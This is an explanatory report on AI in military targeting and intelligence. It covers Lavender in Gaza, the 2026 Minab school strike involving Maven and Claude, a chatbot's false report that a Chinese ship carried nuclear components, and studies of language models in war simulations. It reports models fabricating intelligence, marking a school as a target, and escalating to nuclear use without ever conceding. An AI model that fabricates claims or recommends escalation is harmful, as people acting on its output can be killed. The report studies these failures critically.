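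A strike makes checking harder still. Investigators can no longer question or watch the man, and his phone and papers may be under the rubble. Suppose an army records each dead target as a militant unless it finds evidence that he was not one, and it finds that evidence for one mistake in ten. If the true error rate were 28%, its records would show 2.8%. If developers added the dead recorded as militants to the list of known members, the next version of the model would train on the undetected mistakes. The IDF does not appear to have said publicly how it classifies men killed after Lavender flagged them, so it is unclear whether either problem occurred.

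Its count of dead militants is uncertain. The source who spoke to JNS said that the military had officially identified 15,000 dead Hamas operatives and expected the true number to be much larger. Hamas has stopped publishing obituaries for its fighters, which gave Israel an outside check on its records in earlier conflicts. Ben Daniel (2026) notes in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza* that Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total death toll of around 70,000 in January 2026. Whether many of the dead were militants or civilians is therefore in dispute.

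The IDF says that it examines the results of its strikes. In a rebuttal that Fabian quotes at length in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, it says that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, and that it regularly updates Lavender and verifies the data. This is useful feedback, but the reviews concern unintended harm to civilians and might not check whether the intended target was a militant. The IDF has also not said whether the findings are added to the database. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody outside can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

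### Policy and the model

Many of the deaths that the officers described would have happened even if Lavender had made no mistakes. Strikes on correctly identified militants at home also killed their families. Sometimes a bomb hit the house when the militant was away, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was there. Abraham and Szor therefore blame orders and policy, and they call the mass killing of civilians intentional. The IDF rejects this and says its rules prohibit directing strikes at civilians.

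A calculation with invented numbers supports the narrower claim that policy mattered more than model errors. Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes, each strike kills five bystanders, and 10% of the targets are not militants. The strikes kill 5,000 bystanders and 100 misidentified men, or 5,100 civilians in total. A perfect model would prevent 100 of the strikes and save 600 people. A policy that halved the number of bystanders killed per strike would save 2,500. Even if 28% of the targets were not militants, a perfect model would save 1,680 people, still fewer than the policy would.

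But this calculation assumes a fixed number of strikes, and the software may have increased that number. Ben Daniel retells a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already wanted destruction on this scale and that AI made it possible.

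In the same account, Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings. This suggests much of the bombing could have gone ahead without any software. The 15,000 targets also included some that Lavender had not flagged, so the total doesn't show how many strikes Lavender added.

In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the military said its AI tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. That could be true of the average strike even if the tools increased total deaths by making more strikes possible. The senior officer who described the lower thresholds also defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is reasonable, since grieving analysts working under the same pressure might have drawn up a worse list by hand, but there is no public evidence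 comparing the two methods.

The analyst's review should have caught wrong flags. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. An hour each would take 37,000 hours, which 100 analysts working twelve-hour days could finish in about a month. If the officers' account is right, commanders chose to avoid that delay. Automation bias may have contributed, but these officers said the army had not required a thorough check. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post's reporting, says some senior officers debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny and whether the focus on AI had weakened Israeli intelligence.

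## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American planners had listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The mistake seems to have started with a database entry that nobody corrected. Because the planners were using the Maven Smart System, many people suspected instead that AI had picked the wrong building.

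The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and said they could share only part of its findings. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, so outsiders can't check the officials' account against the documents.

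### The attack and the death toll

The missiles struck while children were in class, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. An Iranian governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the time at around 10:45 a.m. On 7 March President Donald Trump said that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day, according to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran is not known to have, striking next to the school.

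According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, a UN fact-finding mission determined in September that the school was "the intended point of impact" of the missiles. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. But the UN mission found no sign of military use at the school, and an active base next door would not explain why the attack's planners aimed at a school.

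Published death tolls range from more than 150 to about 180. Early reports by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Lawfare and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175. In May, Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gave over 170, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. Bloomberg's September investigation and the UN mission both put the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children according to Bloomberg and about 120 according to the UN mission. An Iranian prosecutor, quoted in machine translation in The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*, listed 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, since two later investigations roughly agree with the prosecutor's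 count.

### An entry nobody corrected

According to a preliminary Pentagon finding reported by Defense One (2026), the school building was part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground in 2018. The school also operated openly. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's (2026) article for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

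In 2026, the main US database of military sites still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An American intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but wrote a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the site's entry would not have shown it.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the problem to two databases, MIDB and MARS, and a delayed transition between them. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both, did not directly address the flaws or the delay when Bloomberg asked about them. It said its assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis.

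NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commercial image, because the painted walls and football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. The officials' images may have been older or less detailed than the commercial one, or the officials may have seen the buildings without recognising them as a school.

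Old records become a serious problem even if few sites change each year. Suppose one military site in a thousand becomes civilian each year. If nobody updates the database, about 1% of its entries will be wrong after ten years. A list of 1,000 targets would then include about 10 civilian sites that look the same on the screen as the other 990.

### The reviewers

The compound in Minab was what the US military calls a deliberate target, meaning that planners selected it in advance. Albergotti's sources say it was probably on a list the US had compiled over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for an automated comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for one for Minab.

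The reviewers had little time. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, says that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, which shortened the planning. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, planners reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets in a few days, work that would previously have taken weeks or months. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over five twelve-hour days would have 3.6 minutes for each.

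Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is different when a country chooses to start the operation. Troops under attack may have no time to plan, but the United States had a list of fixed sites and helped decide when the war would begin.

About three dozen people handled the Minab target before the first missile was launched. Lawyers checked that it was a lawful military target, and specialists estimated the harm to civilians. The commander had to decide whether there was enough intelligence and whether the precautions for civilians were adequate, and answered yes to both. The investigators found that people throughout the process were very confident that the site still belonged to the Revolutionary Guard.

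Many of these people could have done their own jobs properly and still missed the error. A lawyer asked whether a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is a lawful target in a war with Iran will correctly say yes. Someone estimating civilian deaths at a naval facility will not assume it contains classrooms full of children.

Suppose each of 36 reviewers independently examines what is on the site, and each has a 10% chance of noticing that the label is wrong. The chance that all of them miss it is

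$$0.9^{36}\approx 2\%$$

If only two of them examine the site and the other 34 rely on the label, the chance rises to $0.9^2$, or 81%. The 34 may catch other mistakes, such as an unsuitable weapon, but they cannot catch a wrong label.

### What Maven and Claude did

Maven combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images and intelligence reports, so planners can work in one program. Albergotti writes that it can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend munitions. It also contains language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scan and summarise documents. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted from The New York Times, says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

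Maven played a large part in the whole campaign. According to Klare, senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The New Indian Express cites a Washington Post report that Maven was generating and ranking targets during the operation. Cooper said AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, while people still made the final decisions. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. The inquiry officials said Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

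The software's part in choosing the school is much less clear. The site was already in the database, so the military did not need software to discover it. Albergotti's article says the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. No public evidence suggests that Maven's image recognition, which had poor accuracy in bad weather in earlier tests, misread a picture of the school.

According to the inquiry officials, the site's entry went into Maven with many others, and the site "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. It is unclear from the published account whether software or a person recommended it. If Maven ranked sites by their value to Iran's navy, the wrong label could have moved the school up the list. It is also unknown whether Claude summarised any documents about Minab. If it did, and the documents all came from the main database, even an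 accurate summary would have repeated the error.

Defense One argues that Maven allows targeting to move faster than people can validate each step. This is plausible, but Maven reportedly shortened the work of preparing lists, not of finding out what was at each site. Commanders could have used the hours they saved to check more sites, but they used the faster system to meet a demand for more than 1,000 targets.

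### The missing check

The inquiry officials said some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date information or contradictions in the intelligence about possible targets. Apparently, Maven either did not check the Minab entry for these problems or checked it and gave no warning. The officials could not explain where the expectation came from. They did not say whether anyone who held it had worked on the Minab target, so its effect on this strike is uncertain.

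A program can display records from 150 sources together without checking whether they agree, but users can easily assume that it compares them. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract sets out. Palantir had staff at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, including former senior officers, but their job was to keep the software running.

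Such a belief can make a team worse at finding errors than it was before it had the software. Suppose an analyst who looks at the age of every record catches 80% of the outdated ones, and a working software check would catch 90%. The table shows the share of outdated records that get through, assuming the analyst's and the software's mistakes are independent.

| | Analyst checks | Analyst leaves it to the software |
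|---|---|---|
| Software checks | 2% | 10% |
| Software does not check | 20% | 100% |

An analyst who believes they are in the top right situation sees a reasonable trade, since the software catches more errors than a person would and leaves time for other work. If the software does no checking, the analyst is actually in the bottom right. Even a minority of analysts with this mistaken belief can do damage. If a quarter of analysts hold it and each record goes to one analyst, the share of errors that gets through rises from 20% to 40%.

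Experience may not correct the belief, because software that checks a record and finds no problem looks the same to the user as software that never checked. If 1% of records are out of date, a check that catches 90% of them would raise a warning on about nine targets in every thousand. A planner who handles 50 targets would have a 64% chance of seeing no warnings even if the check worked. Over 1,000 targets, that chance would fall to about one in 8,000. Someone counting warnings across the whole command might have realised that the check did not exist, but an individual planner had little reason to suspect it. A command could also test the software by adding a few records that it knows are out of date and seeing whether they are flagged.

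This differs from the automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn tested, in which people received a wrong recommendation and could examine it before deciding whether to follow it. Some staff at Central Command may have expected a warning if something was wrong, and none came. Training them to question Maven's answers might not have prompted them to ask which checks it ran.

### Data, people or AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human mistake, not one caused by new technology. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and keep the target lists. Lawfare also blamed the Defense Department rather than the use of AI. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources agreed that the data was out of date but added that some staff had relied too much on Maven. These sources were closer to the evidence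 because they had worked on the inquiry, but they may have had their own views about who should take the blame, and nobody can assess what they left out.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates the software caused the Minab strike. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, but it could be right about the software while Bloomberg's sources are right about the staff, because users can rely on a program for something its contract doesn't require, even if it does everything the contract does require.

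On the public evidence, the original failure was bad data. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the target if they had identified it as a school, and a correct entry would have shown that it was one. Even a perfectly accurate recognition model would not have helped if nobody used it to examine the site. Bad data explains only how the school got onto the list. Reliance on Maven, the rushed schedule, and the reviewers' shared trust in the label may help explain why it stayed there.

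The UN mission held the United States responsible, concluding that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission is not a court, and the US government rejects its assessment.

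Albergotti goes beyond his sources' account of the cause and argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. A closer look at satellite images, or an internet search, could have revealed the school. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes a later test by the AI testing company Vals. Researchers gave several companies' models public satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the compound. They asked the models to mark military targets, sometimes no more than three, and counted how often they marked the school. Claude Opus 5.5 marked it most often, in 69% of trials when the researchers said the images were real and in 72% when they said the images came from a video game.

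The test is good evidence against trusting a language model to recognise a school from above. It is weaker evidence about whether AI could have prevented the strike, because the researchers asked the models for targets, not whether a site on an existing list had changed its use. The models also apparently had only the pictures to go on, and a model that could search Iranian business listings for the address might well have found the school. The test does not show what Claude did in February either, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model and the researchers did not examine the military's system. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that today's leading models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

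### The civilian-harm team

The Pentagon once had staff who looked for civilians near targets. It expanded this work after a misidentification led to an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says that the programme became formal in 2022 and had about 200 people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of it, and Bloomberg's sources put the cut at roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though Newswav reports that it regained a handful of posts during the Iran operations.

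Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The inquiry officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to exclude the team from planning and operations. The rules did not require a review by the team, but it had become routine in recent years.

These specialists might have been more likely to find the school than another lawyer or weapons planner. They map the civilian surroundings of a target and assess whether civilians are present, so they have a reason to look for schools regardless of what is in the military entry. They also suggest ways to attack with less risk to civilians, though no choice of weapon or timing would have made a primary school a legitimate target.

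Staffing limits how many targets reviewers can examine. In five twelve-hour days, ten people could review 600 targets at an hour per target, while one person could review 60. Even the full team of ten would have missed 400 of 1,000 targets unless it spent less than an hour on some. It would presumably have started with sites near homes, which could have included a compound on the edge of a city. The inquiry officials were not sure that a review would have raised doubts about Minab. The team also could not have helped if commanders had still decided not to involve it.

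### After the strike

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. The additions suggest that the check some staff had expected was possible to build, but they don't show that the earlier version was defective, since a company can add a feature that its contract never required.

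The new check can only compare information it can access. If the 2019 note were still in an unconnected system, Maven would need some other sign that the site had changed, such as a recent satellite image. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services like Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This could work even if the software is often wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the 990 that are current. That makes about 59 flags, of which about 50 are false alarms. That error rate would be terrible if a flag led to an attack, but here a flag leads to a review that takes an analyst perhaps an hour. Reviewing every flag would take about 59 hours and could prevent nine strikes on the wrong kind of site.

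Most of the Pentagon's findings are still secret. By early March, a preliminary review had judged that American forces were probably responsible. Pentagon officials said a general from outside Central Command then took over the inquiry, and lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Egypt Independent. Central Command has held it since. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". By September, officials were saying it had been almost complete for several months.

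In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to delay the report's release until after the US elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. This might not help if the Pentagon never declares the report complete. The Senate's draft is also intended to force the report's release. By early December 2026, a month after the elections, there was no public sign of the report.

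## A chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had based it on a chatbot's answer. Officials examined the evidence shortly before the boarding and called it off, whereas at Minab about three dozen people had handled the target without stopping the strike.

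### The reported events

CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

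One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Armed troops were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

The evidence for this is weaker than the number of headlines suggests, because other news outlets repeated CNN's account without adding sources of their own. According to Ynetnews, CNN's account of the preparations came from four anonymous people. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not answer CNN. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story to the Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously.

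Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate both this incident and Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter is based on press reports, so it doesn't corroborate CNN's sources either. The senators write that the Pacific branch distributed the false report, while CNN places the analyst in the parent command.

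Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used. In most accounts, including Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, the chatbot itself combined public information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it both. If the chatbot searched classified databases itself, it was presumably a government system. If the analyst pasted the material in, it could have been any chatbot, though putting secrets into a commercial one would have been a serious security breach. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so a government system may not have been much more accurate than a commercial one.

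### An invention or a bad inference

The chatbot's error is hard to classify because CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Many reports call the error a hallucination, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot as making up its conclusion. CNN's sources said more broadly that the chatbot had misidentified the material.

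A fabrication would be a claim with no basis in the documents, such as a report of centrifuge parts that the manifest never listed. But the manifest may have listed something ambiguous, such as vacuum pumps, carbon fibre or high-strength steel, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also go into machines that enrich uranium. A chatbot that read "vacuum pumps" correctly and concluded that they were for a nuclear weapons programme would have drawn a bad inference.

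That inference is especially risky because few shipments of such goods are for weapons programmes. Suppose 20,000 shipments a year contain these goods and two of them are for a weapons programme. A model that flags both and correctly clears 99% of the innocent shipments would still produce about 200 false warnings, so only about 1% of its warnings would be right.

Either kind of mistake would be a model error if the intelligence about the manifest was accurate. If an intercepted message misdescribed the cargo, the original fault would be bad data. CNN's sources blamed the chatbot, but outsiders can't check that claim without the manifest.

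### Why language models fabricate

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the text so far, picks one and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer $w_1,\dots,w_n$ to a question $q$ is

$$\Pr(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(w_i\mid q,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

These probabilities describe which text is likely to follow, and no term in the formula depends on what is in the ship's hold. In a conversation about a Chinese ship, a war with Iran and secret cargo, "centrifuge components" may be a likely phrase whatever the crates contain.

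*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training doesn't remove these errors. A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as the spelling of plurals, by learning the pattern, but it can learn arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, only by seeing them in training. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A part number on a freight document is closer to this second kind of fact.

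Scoring then discourages models from admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

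$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p>t$$

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a guess with an even chance of being right loses four points on average. Developers who trained and tested models this way would reward "I don't know" whenever the model was less than 90% sure. This scoring works only as well as the model's calibration, because a model that is wrongly 95% sure will still answer.

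Error rates also depend heavily on the task. In OpenAI's April 2025 tests, its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions in a set about public figures and 51% in a set of difficult short factual questions. Newer models do better, but people who judge a chatbot by everyday experience may still misjudge how often it is wrong on other tasks.

The analyst's work on the ship combined several tasks of this kind. Converting notes into a standard format is easy for a language model, because the notes contain all the necessary information. Identifying an unfamiliar product from a line on a manifest is harder. Linking that product to a secret weapons programme requires evidence about the buyer and the intended use, which a manifest may not contain. Someone who has watched a chatbot format fifty reports perfectly has learned almost nothing about whether it can make that link.

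Search helps by giving the model real documents to draw on, but it also introduces new errors. The model may link the ship's cargo to the wrong company because the names are similar, or combine two accurate but unrelated records. The answer can then cite a real source for every sentence and still reach a false conclusion.

### What the report format hid

Intelligence services have long known that their sources can be wrong, and they have standard ways to mark doubt in their reports. Many Western militaries grade each item with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The two grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a mistake. If an agent with a long record of accuracy sends a message that other evidence makes doubtful, the item might be graded A4.

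American rules for finished analysis go further. *Analytic Standards*, a 2015 directive that covers all US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate the underlying intelligence from their assumptions and judgements. It also assigns probabilities to words, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. Analysts can separately state high, moderate or low confidence, depending on the strength of the evidence. A companion directive requires them to cite their sources in enough detail for readers to find and judge them.

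Under these rules, a careful report on the ship might have said that the manifest listed certain pumps, that an analyst judged them unlikely to be for a weapons programme, and that confidence was low because nothing identified the buyer. A commander who read that would have asked for more information before sending a boarding party.

It is not public whether the report cited sources or stated a level of confidence. The Maritime Executive describes it as formatted like any other report and writes that commanders treated it as accurate. If it listed sources, they may well have been genuine, since the analyst had started from real intelligence about a real manifest. But the conclusion came from the chatbot. A grade for the intercepted message would not apply to the chatbot's interpretation of it, and neither of the traditional grades was designed for a machine's inference.

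An editor can often spot weak evidence in a draft written by a person. An inexperienced analyst who doesn't understand a cargo list may write vaguely, leave a section blank or misuse a technical term. A language model writes fluently even when it is wrong, and it can fill every section of a template. When the analyst used AI the second time, it may also have removed any hedges left from the first answer, although no outsider has seen the drafts.

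A standard format earns trust because of the work that normally goes into it. Suppose 90% of reports in a certain format are accurate, because analysts check each one. If a fifth of the reports now come from a quicker process and only 60% of those are accurate, overall accuracy falls to

$$0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.60=84\%$$

A drop in overall accuracy from 90% to 84% is easy to miss in daily use. But the quick reports are wrong four times in ten, and they look exactly like the others. Marking the reports that relied on a chatbot's judgement would let a commander distinguish them from the rest.

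Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust it, which would be automation bias. The accounts don't give this analyst's age or experience, or indicate whether a supervisor reviewed the report before it went out. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that no information is available on what checks anyone made before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

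### The check before the boarding

Someone caught the false report the old way, by going back to the underlying intelligence. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while other accounts mention only officials. Nobody has explained why they checked.

One plausible reason is that the decision was so serious. Boarding a ship that belongs to a nuclear-armed country is rare and dangerous, so commanders would want to know what their troops might find, and where. Specialists in handling nuclear materials might have asked which components to expect. To answer such questions, someone would have to open the original documents.

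If that is what happened, people checked the report because the stakes were high. The same chatbot error about a minor smuggler might have added a name to a watchlist without anyone rereading the manifest, and later reports could then have cited the false entry. One source told CNN that the ship was not an isolated case, and The Indian Express reports similar fabrications elsewhere in the intelligence community. The sources did not describe the other cases or say how many there were. The cases that people caught are also likely to be those where the possible consequences prompted them to check.

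The timing was also fortunate, because a boarding takes hours to organise and commanders can recall aircraft. A missile already in flight leaves no time to correct a mistake. Even so, the forces came close enough that the incident counts as a near miss, and the public learned of it months later from anonymous sources.

### Chatbots across the US military

The Pentagon wants almost all its personnel to have the kind of tool the analyst was using. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI strategy that includes a goal of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the strategy memo calls for giving the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading American models at all classification levels.

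The main service for this is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used it, writing tens of millions of prompts in five months. That is over 40% of the workforce, but they didn't necessarily use it heavily. If the total was 40 million prompts, the average user wrote about 31, or one or two a week.

Even a small error rate can produce many errors at that scale. If one prompt in 100,000 led to a serious false statement that someone copied into an official document, 40 million prompts would produce 400 such statements. The real rate is unknown. Much of the use is probably administrative, where a mistake might affect a travel form. GenAI.mil also started with unclassified work, so its user count doesn't measure how many intelligence analysts use chatbots on secret networks.

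Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different instructions, and have no single set of rules for verifying what AI produces. The older standards for sources and confidence still apply to analysts. But an analyst can follow a rule that requires describing the sources and still not know how to check a chatbot's summary of them.

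The senators want standards to ensure that no published intelligence contains errors generated by AI. Nobody can guarantee that, just as nobody could for human errors. Shen Yi of Fudan University made a more modest criticism in the Chinese state-run Global Times, warning of the risks when speed comes before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

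### Language models in simulated crises

In the ship incident, the chatbot supplied a false fact and people decided how to respond. Researchers have mostly studied cases where a language model receives accurate information about an imaginary crisis and chooses the response itself.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments. In each run, copies of one language model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, including sending a message, signing a trade deal, invading a neighbour and launching a nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, an early version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions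 and avoid harm. Each model played three scenarios ten times each. One scenario began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at least some of the time, often in sudden jumps that the researchers found hard to predict. Countries tended to build up arms against one another, even when the game began in peace. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base was the least predictable model, and in one run the reason it gave for a nuclear attack was roughly that it had the weapons and so should use them.

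The team scored escalation by adding 4 points for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack, and subtracting 2 for a peaceful step. These weights are a matter of judgement, as they would be on any such scale. Fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike, so a high average could come largely from posturing. The models are also several generations old, and the results are now mainly useful as history.

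Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an actual action, which could differ to allow bluffing. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

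At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Eight countries run by copies of one model | Two leaders, usually run by different models |
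| Models | Five, the newest from 2023 | Three, from 2025 |
| Games | Ten per model in each of three scenarios | 21 |
| Nuclear use | Rare | Tactical use in 95% of games |

The two nuclear results are hard to compare, because Payne's games began in a nuclear crisis and many of Rivera's began in peace. Payne's sample is also small. Even if the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. The rules also added accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games and made an action more severe than the model had chosen. Real crises have accidents too, but the designer chose how often they happened in these games, so the amount of escalation partly reflects the rules.

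### What changes the result

GPT-5.2 was cautious in Payne's open-ended games and won none of them. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply near the end and won 75% of the time. Someone who had tested only the open-ended version would have called the model restrained, perhaps too restrained to be useful.

A model's advice can also depend on how a question is worded. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly asked several models for written advice on the same crisis. The advice varied in substance from one attempt to the next. For most of the models, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness built into the software did. Two staff officers who asked the same question in different words might therefore bring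 their commander different plans.

The choice of model also affects the advice. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias between countries, and they often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An office that replaces its model with a newer one may therefore unintentionally change the advice it gets.

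Users can make these models less likely to escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated a version of Rivera's game with two simple changes that needed no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. But users have to know which way a model errs before they can correct it, and a correction that always favours restraint could be wrong when an attack is coming.

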